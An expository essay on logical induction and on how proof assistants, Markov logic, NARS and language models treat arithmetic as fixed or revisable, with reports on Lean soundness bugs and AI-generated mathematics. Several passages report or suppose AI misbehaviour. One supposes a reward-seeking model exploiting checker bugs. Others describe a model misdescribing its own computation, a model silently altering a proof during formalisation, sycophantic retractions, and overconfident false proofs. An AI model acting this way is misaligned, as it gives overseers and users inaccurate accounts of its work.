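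A trader exploits the market if its net worth in plausible worlds never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is a logical inductor.

### A theorem priced at 90 cents

Suppose the price of "2 + 2 = 4" stays at 90 cents forever, and the deductive process lists the sentence on day 100. A trader buys one share every day:

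| Day | Total spent | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.90 | −$0.90 | $0.10 |
| 99 | $89.10 | −$89.10 | $9.90 |
| 100 | $90 | $10 | $10 |
| 1,000 | $900 | $100 | $100 |

Until day 100, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, so the trader could lose everything it has spent. From day 100, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains 10 cents a day. It never risked more than $89.10, and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

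The price must therefore approach 1 fairly quickly. Once the sentence is on the list, the trader's total gain to date is the sum of the reasoner's daily doubts, so that sum must stay bounded. Even a doubt of 1/n on day n is too much, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A doubt of 1/n² would be small enough to keep this trader's gain bounded, so the price never has to reach exactly 1.

In the ordinary Dutch book argument, a certain loss of even one cent shows that a reasoner is irrational. A logical inductor may lose $10 or $10 million to a trader, as long as the loss doesn't grow without limit. Eells objected to Hacking that a bookie who knows no more logic than the agent would miss the agent's mistakes. That objection doesn't apply to logical induction, because the traders include every efficient program, and so any that could keep profiting from a mistake.

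### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion by describing one that does. On day n, it works roughly as follows:

1. Take the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient trader. (To make the list, pair every program with every polynomial, and stop each program when it has used the time its polynomial allows.)
2. Run each trader with a budget of $1, again with a budget of $2, and so on, scaling down any trade that could exceed the budget in a plausible world.
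3. Pool the trades, giving trader number k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/2^(k+b).
4. Find prices at which the pool gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars from today's trades in any world.

The pool gains at most $1 in total (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …). If any single trader could exploit the market, the pool could too, because it makes a fixed fraction of that trader's trades and the budgets limit the other traders' losses. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

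The last step relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Under this theorem, if a continuous rule moves the points of a solid cube without taking any outside it, at least one point stays where it is. Here, each point of the cube is a list of prices for the sentences the pool trades. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the pool would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, but keeps every price between $0 and $1. At a point that doesn't move, the pool buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither trade can make a profit. The exact prices may not be fractions, so the program searches through lists of fractions until it finds one that is close enough.

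Suppose the pool contains two traders. At a price of p, one orders 0.9 − p shares and has a weight of 1, while the other orders 0.3 − p shares and has a weight of 1/2. A negative order is a sale. The orders cancel when

(0.9 − p) + (0.3 − p)/2 = 0, which gives p = 0.7.

The price is a weighted average of the traders' opinions. If the sentence turns out to be false, the optimistic trader loses 14 cents and the other gains 14 cents. The market learns because a trader that keeps losing uses up its budget and has to place smaller orders, which gives it less and less influence on prices.

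For the theorem to apply, a trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. This matters for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would trade at any price. If its orders change continuously, a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. With a new sentence of this kind every day, the price of each sentence on its day approaches 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

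### What the prices learn

For the theorems in this part, Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the input theory is consistent. They show that the price of every sentence settles at a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising back above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. So the order in which theorems are proved can't keep a credence moving forever, as it can for some reasoners that conditionalise on theorems.

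The limiting credences are coherent, with 1 for theorems of the input theory and 0 for sentences it refutes. Coherence in the limit isn't much of an achievement by itself. Demski's 2012 approximation also has it, and a program that gave every sentence a credence of 0 until it found a proof would eventually give each theorem a credence of 1.

Logical induction can become confident in provable sentences before their proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program F gives 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the input theory can't prove this in general. The theory can prove each sentence "F(n) is 0, 1 or 2" separately, by running F on n, but perhaps only after billions of days. If the sentences are easy to write down, the credence on day n in the nth sentence still approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever that day's sentence cost less than, say, 99 cents, wait for the proof to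 make the share worth $1, and then repeat. It would make at least a cent each time and never have more than $1 at risk.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them. Credences can also come to satisfy relations between sentences whose truth values nobody knows. For example, the sum of the credences on day n in "F(n) is 0", "F(n) is 1" and "F(n) is 2" approaches 1, even if there is no sign of which is correct.

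Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient program can use. A likely example, though nobody has proved it, is the digits of π at positions that grow so quickly that nobody can compute the digits in time. If no efficient strategy, even one that consults the market's prices, can pick out digits that are odd more often or less often than half the time, then the reasoner's credence on day n that the nth of these digits is odd approaches 0.5 as n grows. The reasoner doesn't also need a credence of 0.5 in winning a billion dollars, because the implication that would require it is as hard to discover as the digit.

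Logical inductors are also calibrated, in a limited sense. Suppose an efficiently generated list contains only provable or refutable sentences, and the nth sentence is assessed on day n. Among the sentences that get a credence of about 80% on their day, the proportion that are true approaches 80% if it settles. It may not settle if, for example, the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a different remote digit determines whether each group is all true or all false. A credence of 50% in each sentence is then sensible, but at some points nearly all the sentences so far may have been true, and at others nearly all false.

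The theorem that bears most directly on certainty is non-dogmatism. If the input theory doesn't refute a sentence, the limiting credence in that sentence is above 0. Suppose a trader buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than $1. If the price fell towards 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares. Each is worth $1 in a world where the sentence is true, and such a world always remains plausible because the theory doesn't refute the sentence. The trader would exploit the market, so the price can't approach 0. A similar argument, in which the trader sells shares, shows that a sentence the theory doesn't prove has a limiting credence below 1.

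The logical induction criterion doesn't enforce Cromwell's rule on any particular day. If someone set every price to 0 on day 23, the reasoner would still count as a logical inductor, because only its long-run behaviour matters. But a price of 0 or 1 can still change, since the reasoner doesn't get tomorrow's prices by conditionalising today's. Suppose a copying error sets the price of "9,973 is composite" to $1, and the deductive process lists a proof that 9,973 is prime. If the price stayed at $1, a trader could sell a share every day and gain $1 each time, so the price would have to fall towards 0.

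### PA as the input theory

If the deductive process lists the theorems of PA, the credence in each axiom approaches 1, and so does the credence in 2 + 2 = 4. No later discovery can reverse this while PA remains consistent with everything on the list. A world in which an axiom fails stops being plausible once the axiom is on the list, so no trader can make money by betting against it.

The reasoner is given PA's axioms in advance, but it learns from experience to be confident that no one will run into a contradiction. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the credence on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1. The credence in "PA is consistent" has a limit strictly between 0 and 1, because, by Gödel's work, PA can't settle whether PA is consistent.

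If an efficient algorithm generates a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's credence on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are too long for anyone to find. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction would reach the same confidence as a logical inductor about consistent theories, but it would also trust inconsistent ones for a long time.

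### PA as a hypothesis

Now suppose the deductive process lists only theorems of first-order logic, in a language that still contains the symbols of arithmetic. "0 is not the successor of any number" is an axiom of PA but not a truth of logic, so its limiting credence is below 1. The joint credence in PA's axioms is therefore also below 1.

Non-dogmatism about single sentences doesn't guarantee that this joint credence is above 0. PA has infinitely many axioms, and if each had an independent credence of 0.99, the credence in all of them together would be 0. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out with a stronger theorem, uniform non-dogmatism. If a program can generate a list of sentences that are jointly consistent with the input theory, then there is some number ε above 0 such that every sentence on the list has a limiting credence of at least ε.

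Let the nth sentence be the conjunction of the first n axioms of PA. The credence in this conjunction never increases with n, but it stays at or above ε. So if PA is consistent, the joint credence in all its axioms is at least ε. This doesn't conflict with the earlier proof that no program can compute coherent credences that give arithmetic any positive probability, because a logical inductor's credences are computable on each day but coherent only in the limit.

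The theorem doesn't give the size of ε, but a more informative bound holds for any single sentence that the input theory doesn't refute. The sentence's limiting credence is at least C/2ᵏ, where C is an unknown positive constant and k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. Each extra bit halves this bound.

A reasoner of this kind could give up arithmetic. If PA were inconsistent, as Nelson once claimed to have proved, logic alone would refute some finite conjunction of its axioms, and the reasoner's credence in that conjunction would fall towards 0. If PA is consistent, pure logic provides no evidence about whether its axioms are true, and the limiting credence presumably depends on details such as which traders come first on the list. For people's experience with pebbles to count as evidence, the deductive process would have to include reports of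 it, and the language would have to connect those reports with sums.

The reasoner can still do ordinary arithmetic by working conditionally on the axioms. On day n, it divides its credence in "A and the first n axioms" by its credence in the first n axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the resulting conditional credences form a logical inductor for PA. So a reasoner that treats arithmetic as a hypothesis can meet the same criterion as one with PA built in.

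One intermediate option is for the process to list the theorems of Robinson arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA. The credence in 2 + 2 = 4 then approaches 1, while PA's induction axioms, taken together, remain a hypothesis. This is close to what Nelson believed.

### If the input theory is inconsistent

The theorems about learning assume a consistent input theory, but the definition of exploitation also applies to inconsistent ones. If the input theory is inconsistent, the deductive process will eventually list a finite set of sentences that can't all be true, and from that day on no world is plausible. A trader exploits the market only if its net worth in plausible worlds has no upper limit. Since there are plausible worlds on only finitely many days, and a trader's possible gains on those days are limited, no trader exploits the market.

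The same is true of every trader, so any computable prices meet the criterion. A reasoner could price "2 + 2 = 5" at 99 cents forever and still be a logical inductor. Probabilism has the opposite problem, since no coherent credences give probability 1 to every axiom of an inconsistent theory. The pricing program also needs a new instruction for when no plausible worlds remain, because it scales trades by checking those worlds.

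If PA turned out to be inconsistent, a reasoner with PA as input would lose every guarantee, while one with only logic as input would lose its confidence in PA but keep all its guarantees. This is a good reason to keep the input theory small.

### What stays fixed in every version

Propositional logic is fixed in advance, whatever the input theory. "A or not-A" is true in every world, plausible or not, so its price must approach 1 as long as any plausible world remains. A logical inductor therefore can't end up like Weatherson's agent, who has a credence of 0.7 in "A or not-A" where A is an unproved conjecture. On a particular day, the inductor's prices may break even simple rules. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a credence of 0.12 in "A and B" on day 17 alongside 0.01 in B. But traders' gains and losses are calculated only in worlds that obey propositional logic, so such mistakes can't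 last.

Logical induction doesn't fix the laws of "all" and "some" in the same way. In its worlds, "everything is mortal" and "Socrates is mortal" are unrelated sentences, so the deductive process has to list the axioms that connect them. If it didn't, those axioms would be hypotheses too. This doesn't refute Boghossian and Wright, who argued that nobody can coherently abandon instantiation as a rule, because some program still has to substitute "Socrates" into the general axiom before traders can buy or sell the result.

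The reasoner also has to trust everything on the list. Suppose a bug makes the deductive process list "9,973 is composite". If the process also lists the theorems of PA, the input is inconsistent and the criterion no longer rules anything out. If it otherwise lists only logic, there is no contradiction, but PA refutes the false sentence, so the reasoner's credence that PA's axioms are all true must fall to 0. The process also can't withdraw a sentence, so it couldn't handle a case like Baker's theorem, whose accepted proof turned out to be wrong.

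### No deadline

These results establish where the prices end up, but very little about when they get there. Someone who wants to know whether the googolth digit of π is odd can't assume that today's price is reasonable, because the criterion allows prices to be nonsensical for any finite number of days.

No stronger theorem could provide a general way to calculate deadlines. Suppose the input theory can describe computations, as PA can. Suppose also that a program could calculate, for any sentence and any level below 1, a day after which the sentence's credence would always exceed that level if the sentence were a theorem. One could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking its credence against these deadlines. If the sentence is a theorem, the search will find a proof. If it isn't, its limiting credence is below 1 by non-dogmatism, so for some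 level, its credence will be too low on some day after the deadline. But no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem of such a theory, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. It tries one list of prices after another and checks the pool's gains for every combination of truth values, which is infeasible for even 300 sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need.

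Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study inductive logics, which are formal systems that analyse inductive reasoning by assigning probabilities to sentences. They show that several natural systems for the language of arithmetic produce probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can define, which is a stronger condition than being uncomputable. The most natural way of weakening these systems makes the probabilities definable but still not computable. The limiting credences of a logical inductor for PA are also definable, because a program can produce credences that converge to them, but no program can compute them.

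### Choosing without being omniscient

Logical induction also doesn't tell a reasoner what to do, or which questions are worth thinking about. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop a theory of choice for agents that aren't logically omniscient. They point out that assuming omniscience leads to contradictions when an agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent, as happens in games between players who predict each other. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they don't. If each could work out exactly what the other would do, both would choose the winning reply, but no pair of choices lets both win.

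Under the theory, an agent should test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that predict high rewards and whose recommendations earn at least that much. Suppose that each day an agent can either take 40 cents or bet that a remote digit of π is odd, winning $1 if it is. Two hypotheses recommend the bet, one predicting an average of 90 cents a day and the other 50 cents. If about half the digits are odd, the bet earns about 50 cents on average, so only the second prediction holds up. The agent should then mostly take the bet, even though it can't work out any of the digits.

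Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for players who interact. In game theory, folk theorems describe which patterns of behaviour can last when players meet repeatedly. Other work on games between programs relies on proofs. FairBot, for instance, cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that versions of FairBot with limited time either find the proof or don't, with nothing in between. It presents logical induction as one way to assign credences to unproved statements.

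The requirement that Oesterheld and colleagues describe doesn't mention axioms or a list of theorems. An agent could use arithmetic because acting on hypotheses that use it keeps producing the rewards they promise. It would still test rival hypotheses, though perhaps less and less often, so arithmetic would be as open to revision as any other way of choosing. But the tests could be dangerous. A lorry driver who must occasionally act on the hypothesis that an overloaded bridge will hold may be killed before learning from the result.

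## Do AI systems hold arithmetic and logic as fixed or as revisable?

The agent that Oesterheld and colleagues describe is theoretical. Existing AI systems differ mainly in what they treat as certain. In a proof assistant, certainty rests on a small program that checks proofs. Some reasoning systems attach a weight or a record of evidence to each statement, so they can treat almost any statement as uncertain, but they can't change the rules they compute with. A language model learned arithmetic from text along with everything else, and has no separate component for it.

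### How a proof assistant checks a proof

In the proof assistant Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so using modus ponens means applying this function to a proof of A. A person may get help from search programs or an AI, but the result must be a complete proof object. A program called the kernel then works out the object's type by a fixed set of rules. If the type matches the statement, the kernel accepts the proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Coq, renamed Rocq in 2025, works on the same principle.

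Lean defines the natural numbers as zero and whatever one can reach from zero by taking successors. It defines addition by two equations like those in PA, which the kernel treats as instructions. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel computes both sides, gets the same number and accepts. (For large numbers it calls a library for fast arithmetic, so anyone who relies on such a result also trusts that library.)

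Besides these rules, Lean has three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. Together they imply the law of excluded middle. A command lists the axioms behind any theorem, so a mathematician who rejects excluded middle can find and avoid the theorems that use them. She cannot avoid modus ponens this way, because the kernel itself applies it.

Lean's kernel has no credences, and it never revises an axiom because of what it checks. If someone adds the false axiom "9,973 is composite", the kernel will accept a proof from it that 2 + 2 = 5, and the cause would be visible only in the list of axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* therefore lists added axioms among the things a Lean certificate leaves the reader to check, along with shortcuts that bypass the kernel and whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The reader also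 has to trust the computer that runs the kernel.

### When the checker is wrong

A soundness bug lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to prove every statement, because a contradiction implies every statement. In 2015, for example, people found that one of Coq's fast evaluation routines stored certain labels in a single byte. If a definition needed more than 256 labels, the routine mixed some of them up, which made it possible to prove a contradiction in a short file.

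Lean had two soundness bugs in one week of July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious program could make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to bypass its checks. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs that may have been written to deceive.

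Ramana Kumar found a more serious bug, which could be exploited even against comparator and was fixed in Lean on 28 July. When one definition appeared inside another, the kernel built an auxiliary type, and some parameters dropped out of that type before the kernel had checked them. Someone could hide a meaningless expression in such a parameter and use it to prove a contradiction. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that this couldn't happen through ordinary use, because the part of Lean that reads people's files catches the expression. Exploiting the bug required a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

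A second checker gave only partial protection. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, didn't have this bug. But a repository about the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, because nanoda had an unrelated bug. An honest mistake will hardly ever trigger both bugs, but someone who knows about them can do it every time. An AI system that gets a reward whenever the kernel accepts its proof might also find such bugs, since a single one would earn it the reward for every problem.

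The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, according to the copy of the postmortem that skybrian posted. They described the fault as a bug in the program, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean. Nobody took the accepted proof as a reason to believe a contradiction. So Lean's logic is revisable in the sense that people can and do rewrite the kernel, but they use their own logic to decide when it needs rewriting.

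Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a version of the kernel written in Lean. Carneiro notes that soundness bugs are rare and generally turn up where developers didn't consider that something could go wrong, so ordinary tests tend to miss them. He aims to have Lean check the theory behind the kernel as well as the program, and reports that this work has already exposed one soundness bug. But according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page, his program derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its faults. The Lean Kernel Arena compares many checkers on a common set of proofs, including some that they should reject. Even if all the checkers agreed, Lean's theory could still be inconsistent, and by Gödel's work Lean can't prove that its own theory is consistent if it is.

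### Rules with a price

Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, lets a designer choose for each rule whether a program may doubt it. Every rule has a weight. A world here is a complete list of which statements are true and which are false, and the probability of a world x is

P(x) = (1/Z) × exp(w₁n₁(x) + w₂n₂(x) + …).

In this formula, wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which the rule holds in world x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional case in which a world breaks a rule of weight w divides that world's probability by eʷ, which is about 148 for a weight of 5. If the weight is infinite, a world that breaks the rule has probability 0.

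Suppose a routine has reported no divisor for 9,973, and a program has these two rules:

- If the routine reports no divisor for a number, the number is prime (weight 3).
- Every whole number above 1 is either prime or composite, and not both (weight 5 in one version of the program, infinite in the other).

| World | exp of the total weight | Probability with weight 5 | Probability with infinite weight |
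|---|---|---|---|
| 9,973 is prime only | e⁸ | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| 9,973 is composite only | e⁵ | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 9,973 is both | e³ | 0.6% | 0 |
| 9,973 is neither | 1 | 0.03% | 0 |

The choice makes little difference until the program receives contradictory information. Suppose one database lists 9,973 as prime and another lists it as composite, and the program conditions on both entries. With a weight of 5, the program moves all its probability to the third world, where both entries are true, and keeps running. With an infinite weight, no world remains, so the formula divides by zero.

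Markov logic cannot treat propositional logic as revisable. The program uses ordinary truth tables to count the cases in which a rule holds, so "prime or not prime" holds in every world. Any finite weight the designer gives that sentence multiplies the figure for every world by the same amount, and dividing by the normalizing constant Z cancels it out. The sentence therefore has probability 1 whatever its weight.

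Programs can also learn the weights from data. If a rule has no exceptions in the data, though chance alone would produce some, the best-fitting weight is infinite. Designers usually prevent this by penalising large weights, which keeps the rule open to correction by later data. This is a form of Cromwell's rule enforced by the designer.

### Evidence for and against

Pei Wang designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) for a reasoner that never has enough knowledge or time. It rates each statement by two numbers instead of one. If w is the amount of relevant evidence and w⁺ is the part that supports the statement, then

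frequency = w⁺/w and confidence = w/(w + k),

where k is a constant, usually 1. Suppose NARS observes people who put two pebbles next to two others and count them. After one count of four, "two pebbles and two pebbles make four" has frequency 1 and confidence 0.5. After 99 counts of four and one count of five, the frequency is 0.99 and the confidence is 100/101, or about 0.99. Separate bodies of evidence add up, so each count makes the rating harder to change. Since no finite amount of evidence gives a confidence of 1, a later count can always change it.

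Inference passes these numbers on. In NARS's rule for deduction, two premises with frequencies f₁ and f₂ and confidences c₁ and c₂ give a conclusion with

f = f₁f₂ and c = f₁f₂c₁c₂.

If "ravens are birds" has frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, and "birds fly" has frequency 0.9 and confidence 0.9, then "ravens fly" has frequency 0.9 and confidence 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. That confidence corresponds to about 2.7 pieces of evidence, compared with nine for a confidence of 0.9.

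Under this rule, confidence falls quickly over a long proof. If each step brings in a new premise with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, the confidence after 50 steps is below 0.005. Wang thinks traditional logic suits pure mathematics, where people choose their axioms and a theorem holds relative to them, so he doesn't want NARS to treat the field this way. NARS can adopt such a theory, but experience has to determine how well the theory applies to pebbles or anything else. Frege drew a similar distinction in arguing against Mill.

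The rules of inference have no frequency or confidence. Wang builds them into the system, which can't revise them from experience. The title of his book *Rigid Flexibility* (2006) fits this combination of fixed rules and revisable beliefs. The open-source version, OpenNARS, does allow some doubt about statements that are true by definition. Their confidence is a setting that defaults to 0.9, the same as for an ordinary report from a user.

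Ben Goertzel and colleagues' Probabilistic Logic Networks also give each statement a strength and a confidence, but they treat the strength as a probability. Their deduction rule adds a term for ravens that fly but aren't birds. Atkinson and Peijnenburg made the same kind of correction to Hume's argument. The formulas that combine the numbers are fixed in this system too.

### Arithmetic learned from text

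A language model predicts the next piece of text. After "2 + 2 =", it gives nearly all its probability to "4", but this is the probability that "4" comes next in the text, not a credence that the sum is true. After a passage from a novel in which a torturer insists that the answer is 5, the model might well predict "5", which would be a correct prediction of the text.

A model can also describe a different procedure from the one it uses. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Its statements about arithmetic therefore don't show which rules, if any, it holds as fixed.

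Accuracy on longer calculations has risen quickly. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as they received more words. Some small models never failed on the first step but lost track much sooner than large ones. A model also became more likely to make a mistake once its earlier answers contained mistakes, so its steps did not all have the same, independent chance of error. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned at length before answering. In a single reply, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about 430.

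Those models are old, and a current one can avoid the difficulty by writing a program. In Epoch AI's tests on the FrontierMath benchmark, for instance, models can run Python code before they answer. The processor then does the arithmetic by fixed rules, and the model needs its grasp of numbers only to write the right program and accept its output.

Early chat models gave up correct answers too easily. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer and asked whether it was sure. A user who challenges every answer gives no evidence that a particular one is wrong, so these revisions differ from the openness to evidence that Cromwell's rule recommends.

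### Confidence and consistency

A language model's stated confidence can be badly wrong in mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam, a January 2025 test, asked models to state their confidence in each answer, and about two fifths of its questions are mathematical. The leading models at its launch got roughly one question in ten right or fewer. Their calibration errors were above 70%, meaning that their stated confidence typically differed from the share of right answers by more than 70 percentage points, so they reported near-certainty in answers that were mostly wrong. Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly, which removes much of the gap without making them any better at recognising a question they can't answer.

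First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, tested whole proofs instead of short answers. Eleven mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions had not been published. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI then ran a newer internal model on the problems, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that at least six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports a later figure of at least five, after experts judged one solution incorrect that OpenAI had been confident in.

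Ten problems are too few to measure calibration, and no one recorded numerical confidences. But the results show that in early 2026, a model's presenting a proof was weak evidence that the proof was correct. If a model offers a proof whether or not it has found one, the offer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's credence. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also notes that proofs for such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

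In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested models with something close to a Dutch book. Their program takes questions about future events, builds logically related ones, such as "A", "B" and "A or B", and prompts a model for the probability of each. They measured inconsistency by how much a trader could gain for certain by betting against the answers. Forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to be more accurate, though a model could be perfectly consistent and wrong about everything. The questions were about events such as elections, so the study measures how well models' ordinary judgements follow logic, not how sure the models are of logical laws.

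A model can recite the probability axioms and still violate them, and Carroll's dialogue suggests why. The axioms it recites are sentences, and the process that produces its probabilities need not apply them. Further training can change that process, but it can also change whether the model adds correctly. Only the enormous amount of training text consistent with 2 + 2 = 4 keeps a bad batch of data from changing the model's answer.

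### A model that proposes and a program that checks

A system can combine the two designs by having a language model write proofs in Lean and submit them to the kernel. If the kernel rejects a proof, the model reads the error message and tries again. This works even if the model is very unreliable. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, 5,000 attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one correct proof, which the kernel will accept. Any uncertainty the model has about arithmetic doesn't make an accepted proof less certain, though one can still doubt the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement of the theorem.

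In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on long-standing open problems. noze reports that each came with a Lean proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, many without a Lean proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain issues, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

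The warning proved correct within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

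Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this isn't an error rate, because it includes only what people found in a day and all three were for the same mistake. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, wasn't surprised that an error had spread between manuscripts, and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified ones first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

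Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, because the number of failures affects how far to trust the successes. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. Suppose the model solved 340 of them and wrote a wrong but plausible proof for each of the other 3,660. If a review let through 1% of the wrong proofs, about 37 would be published alongside the 340 right ones, and about one published result in ten would be wrong. If the check let through only one wrong proof in a million, there would almost certainly be none. These figures are invented, but they show why a careful reader might accept the formalised results and withhold judgment on the rest.

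Asking another language model about a proof is no substitute for checking it with the kernel. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that its author, a mathematician, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". Someone would have to read the proof to find out whether the model was right or was itself hallucinating.

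### What exactly did the computer check?

Even when a result has been formalised, Lean's kernel checks only the Lean code, not the paper that people read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty written proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and this product is −1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took this as a check of the written proof would have trusted a wrong argument.

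The same thing happened, less harmfully, in a far more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with its Lean version. The paper bounds a certain number of derivatives of one function using four more derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem uses five more, so it proves less. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

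Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation of written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This applies to a method that would work for every text, so it doesn't rule out translating particular texts faithfully. To trust one theorem, a reader needs to compare only its statement and definitions with the Lean version, and these are usually much shorter than the proof. To learn from the written argument or reuse one of its lemmas, the reader has to check the argument or lemma too.

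### Errors in the answer key

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, most of which Epoch AI believed were real. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42% of problems:

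| | Corrected | Removed | Left in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 12 | 7 | 43 |

That makes 147 of the original 350 problems. An expert had vetted each one, so a person who treated expert vetting as near-certainty would have been wrong about two problems in five. A faulty problem doesn't always involve a false theorem, since the fault may be in the wording rather than the answer. But if the answer key had been wrong for all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, a model that solved everything correctly would have scored 31 out of 50, or 62%.

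When a strong model and the answer key disagree, either could be wrong. An evaluator that gave the key a credence of 1 would count every disagreement against the model and never find errors in the key. Epoch AI kept ordinary arithmetic fixed but rechecked the answers people had reached with it. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all models' scores rose after the corrections, while their ranking stayed broadly the same.
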